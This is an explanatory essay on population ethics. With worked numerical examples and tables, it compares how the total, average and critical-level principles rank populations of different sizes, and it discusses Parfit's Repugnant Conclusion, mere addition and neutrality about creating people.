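# Total, average and critical-level principles: how they rank populations of different sizes

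## What the three principles measure and how to compute them

Population ethics is the part of moral philosophy and welfare economics that deals with choices affecting how many people will ever live and who they will be. A couple deciding whether to have another child faces such a choice. *Population axiology*, Greaves's survey of the field, gives public examples: funding contraception in poor countries, limiting climate change that would reduce the number of people the Earth can sustain, and dividing life-saving resources between the young, who may go on to have children, and the old, who will not. Judging which outcome is better requires a rule for comparing populations of different sizes. Three simple rules are in use. The total principle adds up everyone's welfare. The average principle divides that sum by the number of people. The critical-level principle subtracts a fixed level of welfare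 from each person's welfare and adds up the results.

In *Overpopulation and the Quality of Life*, the British philosopher Derek Parfit (1986) began with a choice that shows why the rule matters. A country can have slower population growth, which eventually leads to outcome A, or faster growth, which leads to outcome B. B has twice as many people, all of them worse off than the people in A, with worse housing, more crowded schools and more pollution. Within each outcome, everyone is equally well off and every life is well worth living. The lower quality of life makes B clearly worse in one way, but B also contains many more lives worth living, and people disagree about whether that counts for anything and, if so, how much.

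Familiar moral rules do not settle how to rank populations of different sizes, because people developed those rules for cases where the number of people is the same whichever option is chosen. The simplest form of utilitarianism, for example, judges outcomes by welfare alone and gives everyone's welfare the same weight. When populations are the same size, total welfare and average welfare rank outcomes identically. When sizes differ, the two rankings can conflict, and the fixed-number rule does not determine which one to use. Greaves makes the general point that a single rule for fixed populations is compatible with many different rules for populations that vary in size.

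The difficulty comes from comparing populations of different sizes, not from uncertainty about who will be born. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) describes a 14-year-old girl who chooses to have a child now, and so gives the child a poor start in life, though still a life worth living. Had she waited some years, she would have had a different child with a better start. Her choice is not worse for the child she has, because that child would otherwise never have existed. Most people still think it would have been better to wait. Parfit proposed that if the same number of people would live either way, it is bad if those who live are worse off than those who would have lived. This claim applies to the girl's choice, since one child is born in either case, but not to A and B. Parfit noted that several principles imply the claim but conflict with each other when the numbers differ. In a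 later paper, *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*, Parfit sorted all comparisons by whether the outcomes contain the same people, the same number of different people, or different numbers, and judged that different-number cases "raise the hardest questions".

### Welfare, neutral lives and populations

Each principle starts from a list of numbers, one for each person's welfare, meaning how good the whole life is for the person who lives it. Philosophers often call this "well-being" and economists "lifetime utility". The principles leave open what makes a life good. The Victorian philosopher Henry Sidgwick thought it was the surplus of pleasure over pain; others include achievement, friendship or the satisfaction of desires. On any account, it must be possible to add the numbers, so a gain of 3 for one person must be as large as a gain of 3 for another.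 This is a strong assumption, and Parfit thought that there are no such precise differences in quality between different people's lives. He used exact figures only for convenience.

The scale also needs a zero. By convention zero stands for a neutral life, which *The Axiomatic Approach to Population Ethics* (Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson 2001) defines as a life as good as one with no experiences at all. Lives are worth living above zero but not below it. Deciding which actual lives are at zero is a separate and difficult task. The definition compares a life with another possible life, not with never having existed. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson deny that anyone could gain by being brought into existence, because if the person had never existed, there would have been nobody to go without the gain. Parfit thought a person could reasonably hold either view on that question, and the arithmetic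 is the same on both.

In this literature, a population is everyone who ever lives in some possible history of the world, together with the welfare of each, rather than the people alive on a given date. Applying the average principle to a single year shows why. Suppose nine people have a welfare of 10 and one has 5, so the average is 9.5. If the tenth person dies painlessly and nobody else is affected, the average among the living rises to 10, and the principle seems to recommend the killing. If we count whole lives instead, the dead person is still one of the ten who ever lived, but with a shorter life and so lower lifetime welfare, say 3 instead of 5. The average falls from 9.5 to 9.3, and the death counts as a loss. Blackorby and colleagues restrict their principles to complete histories for this reason, and Parfit worded his versions of the average principle to avoid the same absurdity.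 Saving a life therefore makes an existing life longer and never adds a person to the population.

Describing a population as a list of welfare levels simplifies it in two ways. First, the list ignores who has which level, so if Ann and Bob swap levels, every principle still gives the population the same score. Second, the outcomes being compared have to be equal in everything other than welfare, such as whether people get what they deserve or share a culture. Someone who cares about those things can still use the principles, but only to find out what welfare contributes to the overall comparison.

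### "Better" is not yet "ought"

The total, average and critical-level principles rank outcomes only by how good they are. Parfit distinguishes an outcome being worse from an act being morally worse. One outcome can be worse than another without anyone having acted wrongly, for example if more people suffer or die young in an earthquake.

Getting from "it would be better if this child existed" to a duty to have the child takes a further premise. Someone who thinks everyone must always bring about the best available outcome will infer the duty, but few others will. One can believe that a happy child would make the world better and that parents may still decide for themselves, because the decision places a heavy burden on them or because people have rights over their own bodies that no gain in total welfare overrides. Greaves adds that philosophers who accept such limits still need a ranking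 of outcomes, since hardly anyone believes that the goodness of outcomes never matters. The calculations are therefore relevant even to readers who reject utilitarianism as a theory of right action.

### The three formulas

Let n be the number of people who ever live, a their average welfare, and c the critical level. The scores are:

- **Total principle:** na
- **Average principle:** a
- **Critical-level principle:** n(a − c)

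Under each principle, the population with the higher score is better, and populations with equal scores are equally good. *Population Ethics*, an introductory survey for students of utilitarianism, gives the same three formulas with N for numbers and Q for quality of life.

The critical level c is the welfare level at which adding a person, without affecting anyone else, makes the population neither better nor worse. Economists who defend the principle usually favor a positive c, so that adding a life counts as an improvement only if that life is more than barely worth living. Every worked example here uses c = 2.

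To apply a principle, we list everyone who ever lives in each outcome with their welfare levels, score each list with the principle's formula, and compare the scores. The base population from here on is ten people, each with welfare 10, which is small enough to score by hand.

The total is 10 × 10 = 100, and the average is 10. The critical-level score is 80. One can compute it by subtracting the critical level of 2 from each person's welfare and adding up the ten results of 8, or by subtracting 2 from the average and multiplying by ten. Because n(a − c) = na − nc, one can also subtract c from the total once for every person who ever lives, which is sometimes easier and here gives 100 − 20 = 80.

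When c is zero, n(a − c) becomes na, so the total principle is the critical-level principle with a critical level of zero. Blackorby and colleagues treat it as a member of the critical-level family. The average principle does not belong to this family, because no value of c removes the number of people, n, from the formula and reduces it to a.

A score is useful only for comparing populations on the same principle. The base population's score is 100 on the total principle and 80 on the critical-level principle, but this does not mean that it is better according to the first than according to the second.

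### Same numbers, same verdict

In a new population of ten people, five have welfare 12 and five have welfare 9. The total is 60 + 45 = 105, so the average is 10.5. For the critical-level score, the first five contribute 10 each and the other five contribute 7 each, which makes 85. All three scores are higher than the base population's, so the new population is better on all three principles.

The three principles always rank two populations of the same size in the same order. When n is the same in both, the population with the higher average a also has the higher total na. The critical-level score subtracts nc from the total, which is the same amount for both populations (20 in this case), so the order does not change. This holds for any critical level, and whether or not the same ten people exist in both outcomes. All three principles therefore yield Parfit's claim about the 14-year-old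 girl, so her case cannot help anyone choose between them.

All three principles also ignore inequality. Five people at 12 and five at 8 have a total of 100, an average of 10 and a critical-level score of 80, the same as the base population. Readers who think the worse off should have priority can keep the same structure but convert each welfare level so that gains low on the scale count for more, then add up the converted figures. Economists call these versions "generalized". The simple versions are enough to show what happens when population size varies.

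### Different numbers, different verdicts

In a numerical version of Parfit's choice between A and B, A is the base population and B contains twenty people at welfare 6.

| Population | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten people at 10 | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| Five at 12 and five at 9 | 105 | 10.5 | 85 |
| Twenty people at 6 | 120 | 6 | 80 |

B is better than A on the total principle, worse on the average principle, and equally good on the critical-level principle. The rankings differ even though all three are based on the same facts about the same twenty lives.

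B has twice as many people as A, so its total is larger whenever its members are more than half as well off as A's, that is, above 5. Parfit compares this to two bottles of milk, each more than half full, which together hold more than one full bottle. *Population Ethics* gives an example exactly at the turning point, with 100 people at 10 and 200 people at 5. Both populations have a total of 1,000, so the total principle ranks them as equal. With a critical level of 2, the smaller population is ahead by 800 to 600. Under the critical-level principle, the doubled population also ranks higher when its members have more than half as much, but welfare is measured from 2 instead of zero. Members of A are 8 above the critical level and half of that is 4, so the break-even welfare in B is 6.

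The average principle has no such turning point, because the number of people in B does not affect its score. Even at a welfare of 9.9, B would be worse than A.

The three principles differ in how much their rankings depend on where the scale puts zero. Suppose someone decides that a life at 5 in the examples is neutral, and so subtracts 5 from every figure. A becomes ten people at 5, with a total of 50, and B becomes twenty people at 1, with a total of 20. The total principle now ranks A above B, while the average principle ranks them as it did before. This is why Greaves describes the total principle as well defined only once someone has chosen a zero point. The average principle doesn't require a zero point to rank populations, and the critical-level principle requires knowing where the critical level falls on the scale.

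### Where the principles came from

Sidgwick set out the total principle in *Methods of Ethics* in 1874. He observed that human beings can to some extent influence how many people there will be in the future, and asked what utilitarians should conclude from this. If average happiness stays the same, he thought it obvious that more people are better. If extra people lower the average, there is a difficulty that, he wrote, had "never been formally noticed". He resolved it by weighing the happiness of the additional people against the happiness that the rest lose. In the example above, suppose that ten of the twenty people in B would also have lived in A. Those ten lose 4 each, or 40 in all, while the ten extra people have 6 each, or 60 in all, so the population should keep growing. Sidgwick concluded that population ought to be allowed to increase until the number of people multiplied by their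 average happiness reaches its maximum. By the seventh edition of 1907, "encouraged" had replaced "allowed".

The economist John Quiggin (2026), in *Utilitarianism*, complains that Sidgwick asserted this without really arguing for it. The complaint is partly fair. Sidgwick does derive it, but from the premise that the ultimate end is "happiness on the whole", which anyone drawn to the average principle would dispute.

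In the same passage, Sidgwick wrote that political economists of the school of Thomas Malthus, who had warned that population tends to outgrow its food supply, often seemed to assume that no increase in numbers could be right if it lowered average happiness. This is the average principle. He did not name anyone who had defended it. Parfit remarked in 1986 that many economists still appealed to the average principle and that some made it true by definition, citing Paul Samuelson's textbook. Others treated the question as open. Francis Edgeworth's 1879 essay *The Hedonical Calculus* included the number of people among the unknowns in a mathematical problem of maximizing happiness.

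Modern work on these principles dates largely from Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Parfit argued that the total principle leads to what he called the Repugnant Conclusion, that for any population of excellent lives, a large enough population of lives barely worth living would be better. He found the average principle no more acceptable, and he did not finish his search for a satisfactory principle, which he called Theory X.

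In the same year, Blackorby and Donaldson (1984) formally stated the critical-level principle in *Social criteria for evaluating population change*. They used social-choice theory, the mathematical study of how to combine individual welfare into a social ranking, to derive a class of principles they called critical-level generalized utilitarianism. Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson (2005), in *Population Ethics and the Value of Life*, credit Parfit with proposing a fixed critical level as early as 1976. The 1984 article added a set of axioms from which the class follows, so critics could say which axioms they reject. Blackorby, Donaldson and Bossert (1995), in *Intertemporal Population Ethics*, then extended the treatment to histories in which people are born at different dates and live for different lengths of time.

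## When adding people makes a population better

In the simplest change of population size, one more person lives and everyone else's welfare stays the same. Real births always affect other people, at least the parents, but setting those effects aside shows how much the extra life itself counts under each principle.

### The effect of one extra person

Suppose that n people have an average welfare of a, and a new person with welfare u joins them. The total changes by u, and the critical-level score changes by u − c. The new average is (na + u)/(n + 1). Since the old average equals (na + a)/(n + 1), the average changes by (u − a)/(n + 1). Greaves uses the term "contributive value" for the amount that one extra person adds to a population's value.

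If m people whose average is v join instead of one, the total changes by mv, the critical-level score by m(v − c) and the average by m(v − a)/(n + m). For example, adding five people at 8 to the base population raises the total by 40, to 140, and the critical-level score by 30, to 110, but lowers the average by about 0.67, to 9.33.

The next table adds a single person to the base population at five different levels of welfare.

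| Welfare of the added person | Total | Average | Critical-level (c = 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody added | 100 | 10 | 80 |
| 12 | 112 | 10.18 | 90 |
| 8 | 108 | 9.82 | 86 |
| 1 | 101 | 9.18 | 79 |
| 0 | 100 | 9.09 | 78 |
| −1 | 99 | 9.00 | 77 |

On all three principles, adding the person at 12 makes the population better and adding the person at −1 makes it worse. The principles disagree about the people in between because the level above which an addition is an improvement differs. That level is zero on the total principle, 2 on the critical-level principle and 10, the existing average, on the average principle. Adding the person at 8 is an improvement on the total and critical-level principles but makes the population worse on the average principle. Adding the person at 1 is an improvement only on the total principle. Adding the person at 0 leaves the total unchanged and lowers the other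 two scores.

The person at 8 is a hard case for the average principle. This person has a good life, and the other ten still have 10 each. The average falls only because it now includes someone slightly less well off. The principle even implies that preventing this life would be worth a sacrifice. If the ten existing people gave up a total of 1.8 units of welfare so that the eleventh person never lived, their average would be 9.82, slightly higher than the average of about 9.818 with the eleventh person included.

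Spears and Stefánsson (2021) give a more concrete version in *Calibrating variable-value population ethics*. They imagine adding a professor in a rich country in 2020, whose lifetime welfare they place at about the 97.5th percentile of people alive today. If humanity has a long future in which most people are much better off than we are, average welfare across all of history will be higher than the professor's, so adding the professor would make the world worse on the average principle. The example depends on an optimistic forecast, but it would be odd if better prospects for our descendants made it bad to add an excellent life today.

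### The Mere Addition Principle

The Mere Addition Principle is the natural generalization of this complaint. It holds that adding any number of people with lives worth living, without changing anyone else's welfare, does not make a population worse. The principle leaves open whether the addition makes the population better.

Under the total principle, adding people with positive welfare always makes a population better, because it raises the total. Under the average principle, adding them makes the population worse if their welfare is below the existing average. Under the critical-level principle, adding them makes it worse if their welfare is between zero and the critical level. Because these lives count against a population even though they are worth living, the critical-level principle leads to the Sadistic Conclusion that adding people with negative welfare can be better than adding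 people with positive welfare.

Parfit defended the judgment behind the principle with an imagined case set in a past century, before anyone had crossed the Atlantic. In outcome A, people live in Europe, Asia and Africa, and the Americas are empty. Outcome A+ contains the same people, equally well off, and also a population in the Americas whose lives are worse but still well worth living. Neither group knows that the other exists. Parfit asked whether the Americans were such a "blot on the Universe" that it would have been better if they had never lived. He thought few people could honestly answer yes.

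Parfit answered the objection that we have no view on such a strange question. He replaced the Americans with people whose torturers keep them alive in lives much worse than nothing. Everyone agrees that this outcome is worse than A, so we evidently can compare a population with the same population plus some extra people.

Two kinds of objection are stronger. One is that A+ is unequal, while everyone in A is equally well off. Parfit accepted that natural inequality might be a bad feature of A+ but denied that it could justify wishing the worse-off group had never existed. The objection also doesn't support the average principle as it stands, because inequality doesn't affect its rankings. Adding someone at 12 to the base population makes that population unequal too, and the average principle ranks the addition as an improvement.

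The other objection concerns added people who would be far worse off than everyone else. *An Impossibility Theorem for Welfarist Axiologies* (Arrhenius 2000) reports that Parfit came to reject the mere addition principle for such cases. In his comments on the paper, Parfit wrote that most people can readily accept that A+ is worse than A if the added lives are barely worth living. Others would give up the principle because, combined with a modest claim about equality, it yields an argument for the Repugnant Conclusion. Arrhenius cites Blackorby, Bossert and Donaldson as holding that if we must choose between keeping the principle and avoiding that conclusion, we should give up the principle.

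Parfit's later view fits a low critical level much better than it fits the average principle. Someone who shares his view can accept that adding the person at 1 makes things worse. But the view doesn't support saying the same about adding the person at 8, whose life is far better than barely worth living.

### What would make up for the addition

A defender of the average principle might point out that adding the person at 8 lowers the average by only 0.18, or by about 0.002 in a population of a thousand people at 10. But a small change in a large population's average can represent as much welfare as a large change in a small population's average, so it helps to calculate what would offset the addition.

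Suppose that the new person also benefits the existing people, who gain g in total. The new average is (na + g + u)/(n + 1), which equals the old average, a, when g = a − u. The required gain is therefore the newcomer's shortfall from the average, however many existing people there are. For the person at 8, who is 2 below the average, the required gain is 2, which is 0.2 each if there are ten existing people and two millionths of a unit each if there are a million. For m newcomers with an average of v, the required gain is m(a − v).

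On the total and critical-level principles, the existing people could lose some welfare without the addition making the population worse. On the total principle they could lose up to 8 between them, since ten people at 9.2 and one at 8 again have a total of 100. On the critical-level principle they could lose up to 6. On the average principle, the addition is acceptable only if the existing people gain welfare to compensate.

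For all three principles, the break-even change in existing people's welfare is the dividing line minus u. The average principle therefore ranks additions as though its critical level were the current average, which is how Blackorby and colleagues describe it. *How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* (2025), a population economics paper, uses the average principle as its example of a rule with no fixed critical level.

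Because this level changes, adding the same person can make one population better and another worse. Adding someone at 10.1 improves the base population, but if the person at 12 has already joined, the average is 10.18 and adding someone at 10.1 lowers it. The level can also be negative. Blackorby and colleagues give the example of two people with welfare of 6 and −14, whose average is −4. Adding a third person at −2 raises that average, so it counts as an improvement even though that person's life is not worth living. The total principle never has this result, and neither does the critical-level principle if the critical level is zero or higher.

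### The first person in an empty world

All these calculations assume that somebody already exists. If nobody ever lives, the total is zero, and a first person with welfare u makes it u. Arrhenius's statement of the critical-level formula also sets the value of an empty population at zero. With c = 2, a first person at 10 brings the score to 8 and a first person at 1 brings it to −1, so a world containing only the person at 1 is worse than an empty one on this principle.

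The average welfare of an empty population is zero divided by zero, which is undefined. The average principle therefore can't rank an empty world against any other unless we add a stipulation. Blackorby and colleagues note that one can extend any principle of this kind to the empty world by choosing a critical level for that world, which is the welfare at which a single life would be as good as no lives. Zero is an obvious choice, but the definition of an average doesn't require it.

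This gap makes little practical difference. People have already lived, so no choice we face could result in an empty world. Adding a second person raises a bigger problem. If the first person has a welfare of 10, the average principle implies that adding another at 9.9 makes the world worse, even though they would be the only two people ever to live. Greaves observes that the principle is arguably least plausible for populations this small. Some theorists have responded with "variable value" principles, which behave like the total principle when there are few people and like the average principle when there are many.

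### Reasons for and against counting extra lives

The total principle's treatment of added people rests on the idea that a life worth living is good and that more of a good thing is better. In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) tests this idea with a couple deciding whether to have another child. The child's life would be well worth living, and the effects on other people would not be bad on balance. The couple's own reasons for and against are evenly matched, so they expect to be neither better nor worse off. Some people think the child's good life is a moral reason to have the child, which could decide the matter, while others think it is no reason at all.

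People in the second group have to explain why misery seems to count when happiness doesn't. Almost everyone would agree that if the child's life would contain nothing but pain, that would be a reason not to have the child. In *Adding Happy People*, Pummer doubts that anyone has successfully defended this asymmetry. He concludes that we have about as much reason to bring about trillions of happy lives on other planets as to prevent trillions of miserable ones. In *Making People Happy, Not Making Happy People*, Frick (2014) defends the asymmetry as a claim about moral reasons. He thinks there is a strong reason not to create a life that will foreseeably not be worth living, but no reason to create a life just because it will be worth living.

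A positive critical level is a compromise between these positions. With such a level, adding the person at 8 can be an improvement even if adding the person at 1 is not, and the value of an addition depends only on how well the new person's life goes. In the 1990s, the economist and philosopher John Broome thought that no such level could be right. In *The Welfare Economics of Population* (1996), he argued that wherever the level lies, existing people should be willing to make some sacrifice to create a life above it and some sacrifice to prevent a life below it. A low level therefore implies that we should make sacrifices to create moderately happy people, while a high level implies that we should make sacrifices to avoid creating them. He found both implications very hard to accept, and the first also follows from the total principle.

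### Making people happy and making happy people

Broome's objection draws on an intuition he calls neutrality. On this view, the welfare of a person we might create counts neither for nor against creating them, unless their life would be bad. The philosopher Jan Narveson summed it up in 1973: "We are in favour of making people happy, but neutral about making happy people."

Narveson had argued for something like this since the 1960s. In his early work, he argued against the assumption that utilitarians must want as many happy people as possible. Narveson (1967) pointed out that people who don't exist are not a special kind of people whose interests we could neglect. Broome reconstructs two arguments from the same work. According to one, an outcome can be better only if it is better for someone, and existing is not better for a person than never having existed. The other starts from the idea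 that we owe our duty to promote welfare to the people whose welfare it is, so if we don't create someone, we have not failed in our duty to anyone.

The first argument would also rule out the judgement that the outcome would have been better if Parfit's 14-year-old girl had waited to have a child. Anyone who agrees with that judgement already accepts that an outcome can be better without being better for anyone. The second argument avoids this problem, but it is about duties and doesn't settle which outcomes are better.

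Neutrality is nonetheless widespread in practice. When economists estimate the benefits of safer roads, they count the extra years of life for the people saved but leave out the children and grandchildren who will exist as a result. Broome (2005), in *Should We Value Population?*, knew of only one exception, a theoretical paper. The resources that these descendants would use in a crowded world are a poor explanation for leaving them out, because the people saved use resources too and nobody treats that as a reason to let them die.

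Broome suspects that the same intuition explains why the average principle appeals to so many economists, though few have defended it explicitly. Welfare economists want the people who exist to be as well off as possible, and are not particularly interested in adding more people. Maximizing the total seems to conflict with this aim, because adding people can raise the total. Maximizing the average seems to avoid the problem. This is probably the best case for the average principle's view of additions, but it fails because adding people who are better off than the rest also raises the average. Adding the person at 12 does not benefit the ten existing people but still counts as an improvement, while adding the person at 8 counts as a loss. Someone who is neutral about making happy people would reject both judgments.

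Broome showed that no principle can be neutral about both adding a person at 12 and adding the same person at 8, if "neutral" means "equally good". Suppose that each enlarged population is as good as the base population alone. Then the two enlarged populations are equally good. But they contain the same eleven people, and one of those people is better off in the first while nobody is worse off, so the first is better. At most one level of welfare can therefore be neutral for an addition to a given population. For the base population here, that level is 0 under the total principle, 10 under the average principle and 2 under the critical-level principle.

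The remaining option is to say that the enlarged population is neither better nor worse than the original, nor equally good. Broome compares this to a choice between values too different to weigh precisely, such as caring for one's mother and fighting for one's country. A range of welfare levels could then be neutral without contradiction. Some economists have developed this idea into principles with a critical range.

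Broome objects that neutrality of this kind is "greedy". Suppose that every level from 1 to 9 is neutral. Adding a person at 4 to the base population then does not make it worse. Now suppose that one of the original ten falls from 10 to 9 while the newcomer rises from 4 to 8. This is an improvement, since the gain is larger than the loss and goes to the worst-off person. The final population is better than the one before this change, which was not worse than the base population, so it cannot be worse than the base population either. Yet the only differences from the base population are that one existing person has lost a unit of welfare, which is bad, and that there is an extra person at 8, which is supposed to be neutral. The neutral change has cancelled the bad one. Broome argues that if changes in population can do this, they could also cancel the badness of the deaths that global warming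 will cause, and we would have to conclude that warming is probably not bad overall, which he considers absurd.

Unlike the argument against equal goodness, this one does not derive a contradiction. A defender of neutrality can accept greediness, or deny that a neutral addition must leave every other comparison unchanged. *Broome and the Intuition of Neutrality* (2009), a reply to Broome's *Weighing Lives*, maintains that the intuition is defensible if we interpret it correctly.

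In 1996 Broome thought the conflict with neutrality was reason enough to reject a critical level. His chapter *The Neutral Level for Existence* (2004) derives a single neutral level from the book's other assumptions, and by 2005 he had decided to reject the neutrality intuition about goodness instead. He thought that part of it might survive as a claim about what we are morally responsible for, rather than about which outcomes are better.

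## Trading the number of people against how well they live

Parfit's A is a smaller population whose members are better off, and B is a larger one whose members are worse off. To see how each principle trades numbers against well-being, we can ask how many people at some lower level would make a better population than the base population of ten people at level 10.

### Break-even numbers

The table gives the smallest population that beats the base population when everyone in it has the same welfare.

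| Welfare of each person | Total | Critical-level (c = 2) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 12 | 12 | No number |
| 6 | 17 | 21 | No number |
| 3 | 34 | 81 | No number |
| 2.1 | 48 | 801 | No number |
| 1 | 101 | No number | No number |
| 0.1 | 1,001 | No number | No number |

In general, suppose that one population has n people with an average welfare of a, and the other has m people who all have a lower welfare of v. The second population is better under these conditions:

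- **Total principle:** m > na/v, if v is above zero
- **Critical-level principle:** m > n(a − c)/(v − c), if v is above c
- **Average principle:** never, because v is below a

At a welfare of 9, the total and critical-level principles require the same number of people. They diverge as welfare approaches the critical level of 2, because each person then adds very little to the critical-level score. Lowering welfare from 3 to 2.1 raises the required number from 34 to 48 on the total principle, but from 81 to 801 on the critical-level principle. At a welfare of 2 each person adds nothing to the critical-level score, and below 2 each person lowers it, so no number of people is large enough on that principle.

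Blackorby and colleagues graph the same trade-offs, with population size on the horizontal axis and average welfare on the vertical axis. Each of their "isovalue curves" joins combinations that a principle ranks as equally good. Under the total principle, the curve through the base population also passes through twenty people at 5, a hundred at 1 and a thousand at 0.1. Doubling the population halves the average welfare needed to keep the total the same, so the curve falls toward zero but never reaches it.

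On the critical-level principle, the curve through the base population passes through twenty people at 6, eighty at 3 and eight hundred at 2.1, and it always stays above the critical level of 2. Any population whose average is above the critical level is therefore better than any population whose average is below it. On the average principle, the curves are horizontal lines, since no change in numbers can make up for even a slight fall in average welfare.

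### The Repugnant Conclusion

The total principle's falling curve leads to its best-known objection, the Repugnant Conclusion. In Parfit's original statement, for any population of at least ten billion people with a very high quality of life, there is some much larger imaginable population that would be better, other things being equal, even though its members' lives are barely worth living. Writers usually call the first population A and the second Z.

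The total principle entails this conclusion by arithmetic. If the ten billion people in A each have a welfare of 100, their total is one trillion. Slightly more than a trillion people at 1 have a larger total, and so do slightly more than a hundred trillion people at 0.01. However good the lives in A are, and however small the positive welfare of each life in Z is, Z has the larger total if it has more people than A's total divided by the welfare of one life in Z.

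*How to Avoid Both the Repugnant and Sadistic Conclusions* uses the comparison in the table above, between ten people at 10 and 101 people at 1, and describes 10 as a decent quality of life and 1 as barely surviving in poverty. The total principle ranks the 101 people higher, even though both populations are small.

Rejecting the total principle may not be enough to avoid the conclusion. Parfit (2016), in *Can We Avoid the Repugnant Conclusion?*, points out that it also seems to follow from the much simpler belief that anyone whose life is worth living makes the world in one way better by existing. If each life in Z adds something, enough of them would seem to add more than A contains. One could reply that each extra life adds less than the one before, so their combined value never passes some limit, just as a half plus a quarter plus an eighth and so on never exceeds one. Parfit rejects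 this reply because we can't plausibly say the same about lives full of suffering, since an extra one matters no less when there are already many.

### Arguments that the conclusion is true

Some philosophers accept the conclusion. Huemer (2008), in *In Defence of Repugnance*, calls it one of the few genuine theorems of ethics and derives it from three assumptions, using these populations:

- **A:** one million people at 100
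- **A+:** the same million people at 101, and 99 million others at 1
- **Z:** the same 100 million people as in A+, all at 3

The first assumption is that making everyone better off and also adding people whose lives are worth living is an improvement, so A+ is better than A. The second is that, when the same people exist in both outcomes, raising total and average welfare and distributing it more equally is an improvement. This makes Z better than A+, since the total rises from 200 million to 300 million and everyone is equally well off. The third is transitivity, which means that if Z is better than A+ and A+ is better than A, then Z is better than A.

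The first step is harder to reject than Parfit's mere addition, in which the original people gain nothing. Here the original million are better off in A+, so A+ is better even if, as some people think, we should count only the welfare of those who exist in both outcomes. The other 99 million have lives they are glad to live. Anyone who ranks A+ below A must therefore say that a change can make things worse even when nobody has any reason to regret it.

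The average principle ranks A+ below A because average welfare falls from 100 in A to 2 in A+. The critical-level principle also ranks A+ below A, but in this example it ranks Z above A. With a critical level of 2, A scores 98 million, A+ scores zero and Z scores 100 million, because lives at 3 are above the critical level. The principle would rank Z below A if the people in Z had a welfare of 2 or less.

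Huemer also argues for the conclusion without comparing large populations. A welfare of 10 for ten minutes seems as good for someone as a welfare of 20 for five minutes. It also seems as good for two people to have five minutes each at 10 as for one person to have all ten minutes. If both claims are true, doubling the number of people makes up for halving their welfare, and repeating the trade leads to Z. A defender of a critical level would reject the second claim. One life with a lifetime welfare of 10 has the same total as two lives at 5, but with a critical level of 2, the one life scores 8 and the two lives together score 6.

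### Whether the intuition is reliable

These arguments have not persuaded most philosophers, who are more confident that Z is worse than A than that every assumption is true. Huemer therefore tries to explain why Z might seem worse when it isn't. One explanation is that we imagine living in each world and ask which we would prefer. We would all prefer A, but this comparison ignores how many people get to live. Tännsjö (2020), in *Why Derek Parfit had reasons to accept the Repugnant Conclusion*, adds that if we chose A, we would very probably not be among the few people who lived there.

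We are also bad at imagining large numbers and at adding up small amounts. The thought of a billion years of pleasure hardly moves us more than the thought of a million. Huemer gives the example of a sheet of paper, one thousandth of an inch thick, that is folded in half fifty times. Most people guess that the result would be less than a hundred feet thick, but it would be about 18 million miles thick. Similarly, we may fail to see how much value a vast number of slightly good lives could contain.

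Parfit agrees that people make mistakes of this kind, for example about what natural selection can achieve over millions of years, but denies that they explain the intuition. We can understand the claim that *no* number of barely worthwhile lives would be better than A without picturing any particular number. The smaller example supports him, because someone who thinks it would be worse to have 101 people barely surviving than ten people living decently can imagine 101 people. But this person may be asking which group it would be better to belong to, so the example doesn't rule out every bias.

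Tännsjö suggests thinking of A and Z as two possible futures. In A, ten billion people use up the Earth's resources, live very well and are the last generation. In Z, people conserve resources and live poorer lives that are still worth living, and humanity continues for millions of years. Many people who reject the Repugnant Conclusion might prefer this Z. But they might prefer it because they value the survival of humanity, which the total principle counts only through the welfare of the people who live.

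### What a life barely worth living is like

Our reaction to Z also depends on how we imagine its people's lives. Parfit distinguishes three versions. In Short-Lived Z, the lives are happy but very brief, perhaps a day or an hour long. In Roller-Coaster Z, people live as long as the people in A and have all the same good things, but they also suffer so much that their lives are only just worth living. In Drab Z, the lives contain nothing bad and very little good. Parfit once described the good things in such lives as muzak and potatoes, but he later thought that people like us could improve these lives by composing poems or thinking about intellectual problems. He therefore asks us to imagine much simpler creatures, with pleasures like those of lizards basking in the sun.

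Parfit finds Short-Lived Z significantly less repugnant than the others, because some of the best things in life would still exist there. But the Repugnant Conclusion covers all three versions, since it specifies only how good each life is overall.

Some defenders of the total principle say that we underestimate lives that are barely worth living. Petersen imagines privileged people in Scandinavia who find Z repugnant compared with their own very good lives. Tännsjö doubts that such lives are so good. Perhaps ordinary lives, with their ups and downs, are only slightly above zero, and many are below it. Z would then resemble the world we know, and A would contain lives much better than any we can easily imagine.

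In *Totalism without Repugnance*, Nebel (2022) explains a problem with this reply. If the lives of affluent people today are barely above zero, lives only slightly worse than theirs are below zero. On the total principle, a large enough population with these slightly worse lives would then be worse than billions of people tortured throughout their lives. Raising the standard for a life worth living therefore makes the Repugnant Conclusion easier to accept, but makes the corresponding conclusion about lives below zero harder to accept.

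Tännsjö's other argument does not depend on how good our own lives are. He asks us to imagine an A world of ten billion blue whales that live for eighty years, always well fed and never worried, with a lifetime welfare of 1,000 each. In his Z world, a vast number of humans spend a third of their lives asleep, a third anxious or grieving and a third quite happy, for a lifetime welfare of 1 each. Many people would hesitate to say that the whales' world is better. Tännsjö concludes that the usual Z repels us because particular things, such as art or friendship, are lost, not because it contains large numbers of people at low welfare.

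The whale example may correctly explain our reactions, but it doesn't successfully defend the total principle, which ranks every version of Z with a larger total above A, including versions in which art and friendship disappear. As Tännsjö acknowledges, one clear counterexample is enough to refute the principle. He would respond by giving higher pleasures extra weight in the total. Z would then need more people to rank above A, but some number would still be large enough.

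### Higher goods

A more radical response is that no quantity of minor goods can equal a sufficient quantity of the best things in life. In the 1980s, the philosopher James Griffin observed that arguments for the Repugnant Conclusion assume a single scale of welfare on which enough small amounts add up to more than any larger amount. The real numbers have this feature, which mathematicians call the Archimedean property, but Nebel argues that welfare may not be measurable with real numbers in this way. Lives contain goods of many different kinds, which may not add up as volumes of milk do.

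A case with only one or two lives shows why someone might deny the assumption. The philosopher J. M. E. McTaggart compared a million years of knowledge, love, virtue and pleasure with the life of an oyster-like creature with very little consciousness and slightly more pleasure than pain. He concluded that the creature's life would be better if it lasted long enough. Many people find this as hard to believe as the Repugnant Conclusion, even though it doesn't involve creating extra people.

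Nebel suggests describing each life with two numbers, one for important goods such as friendship and knowledge, and one for trivial goods such as mild pleasures. We can still add up each kind of good across a population. If we compare populations by important goods first, and use trivial goods only to break ties, no number of oyster-like lives is better than A. But this rule is too strong, because it also implies that one excellent life is better than any number of lives that contain only trivial goods.

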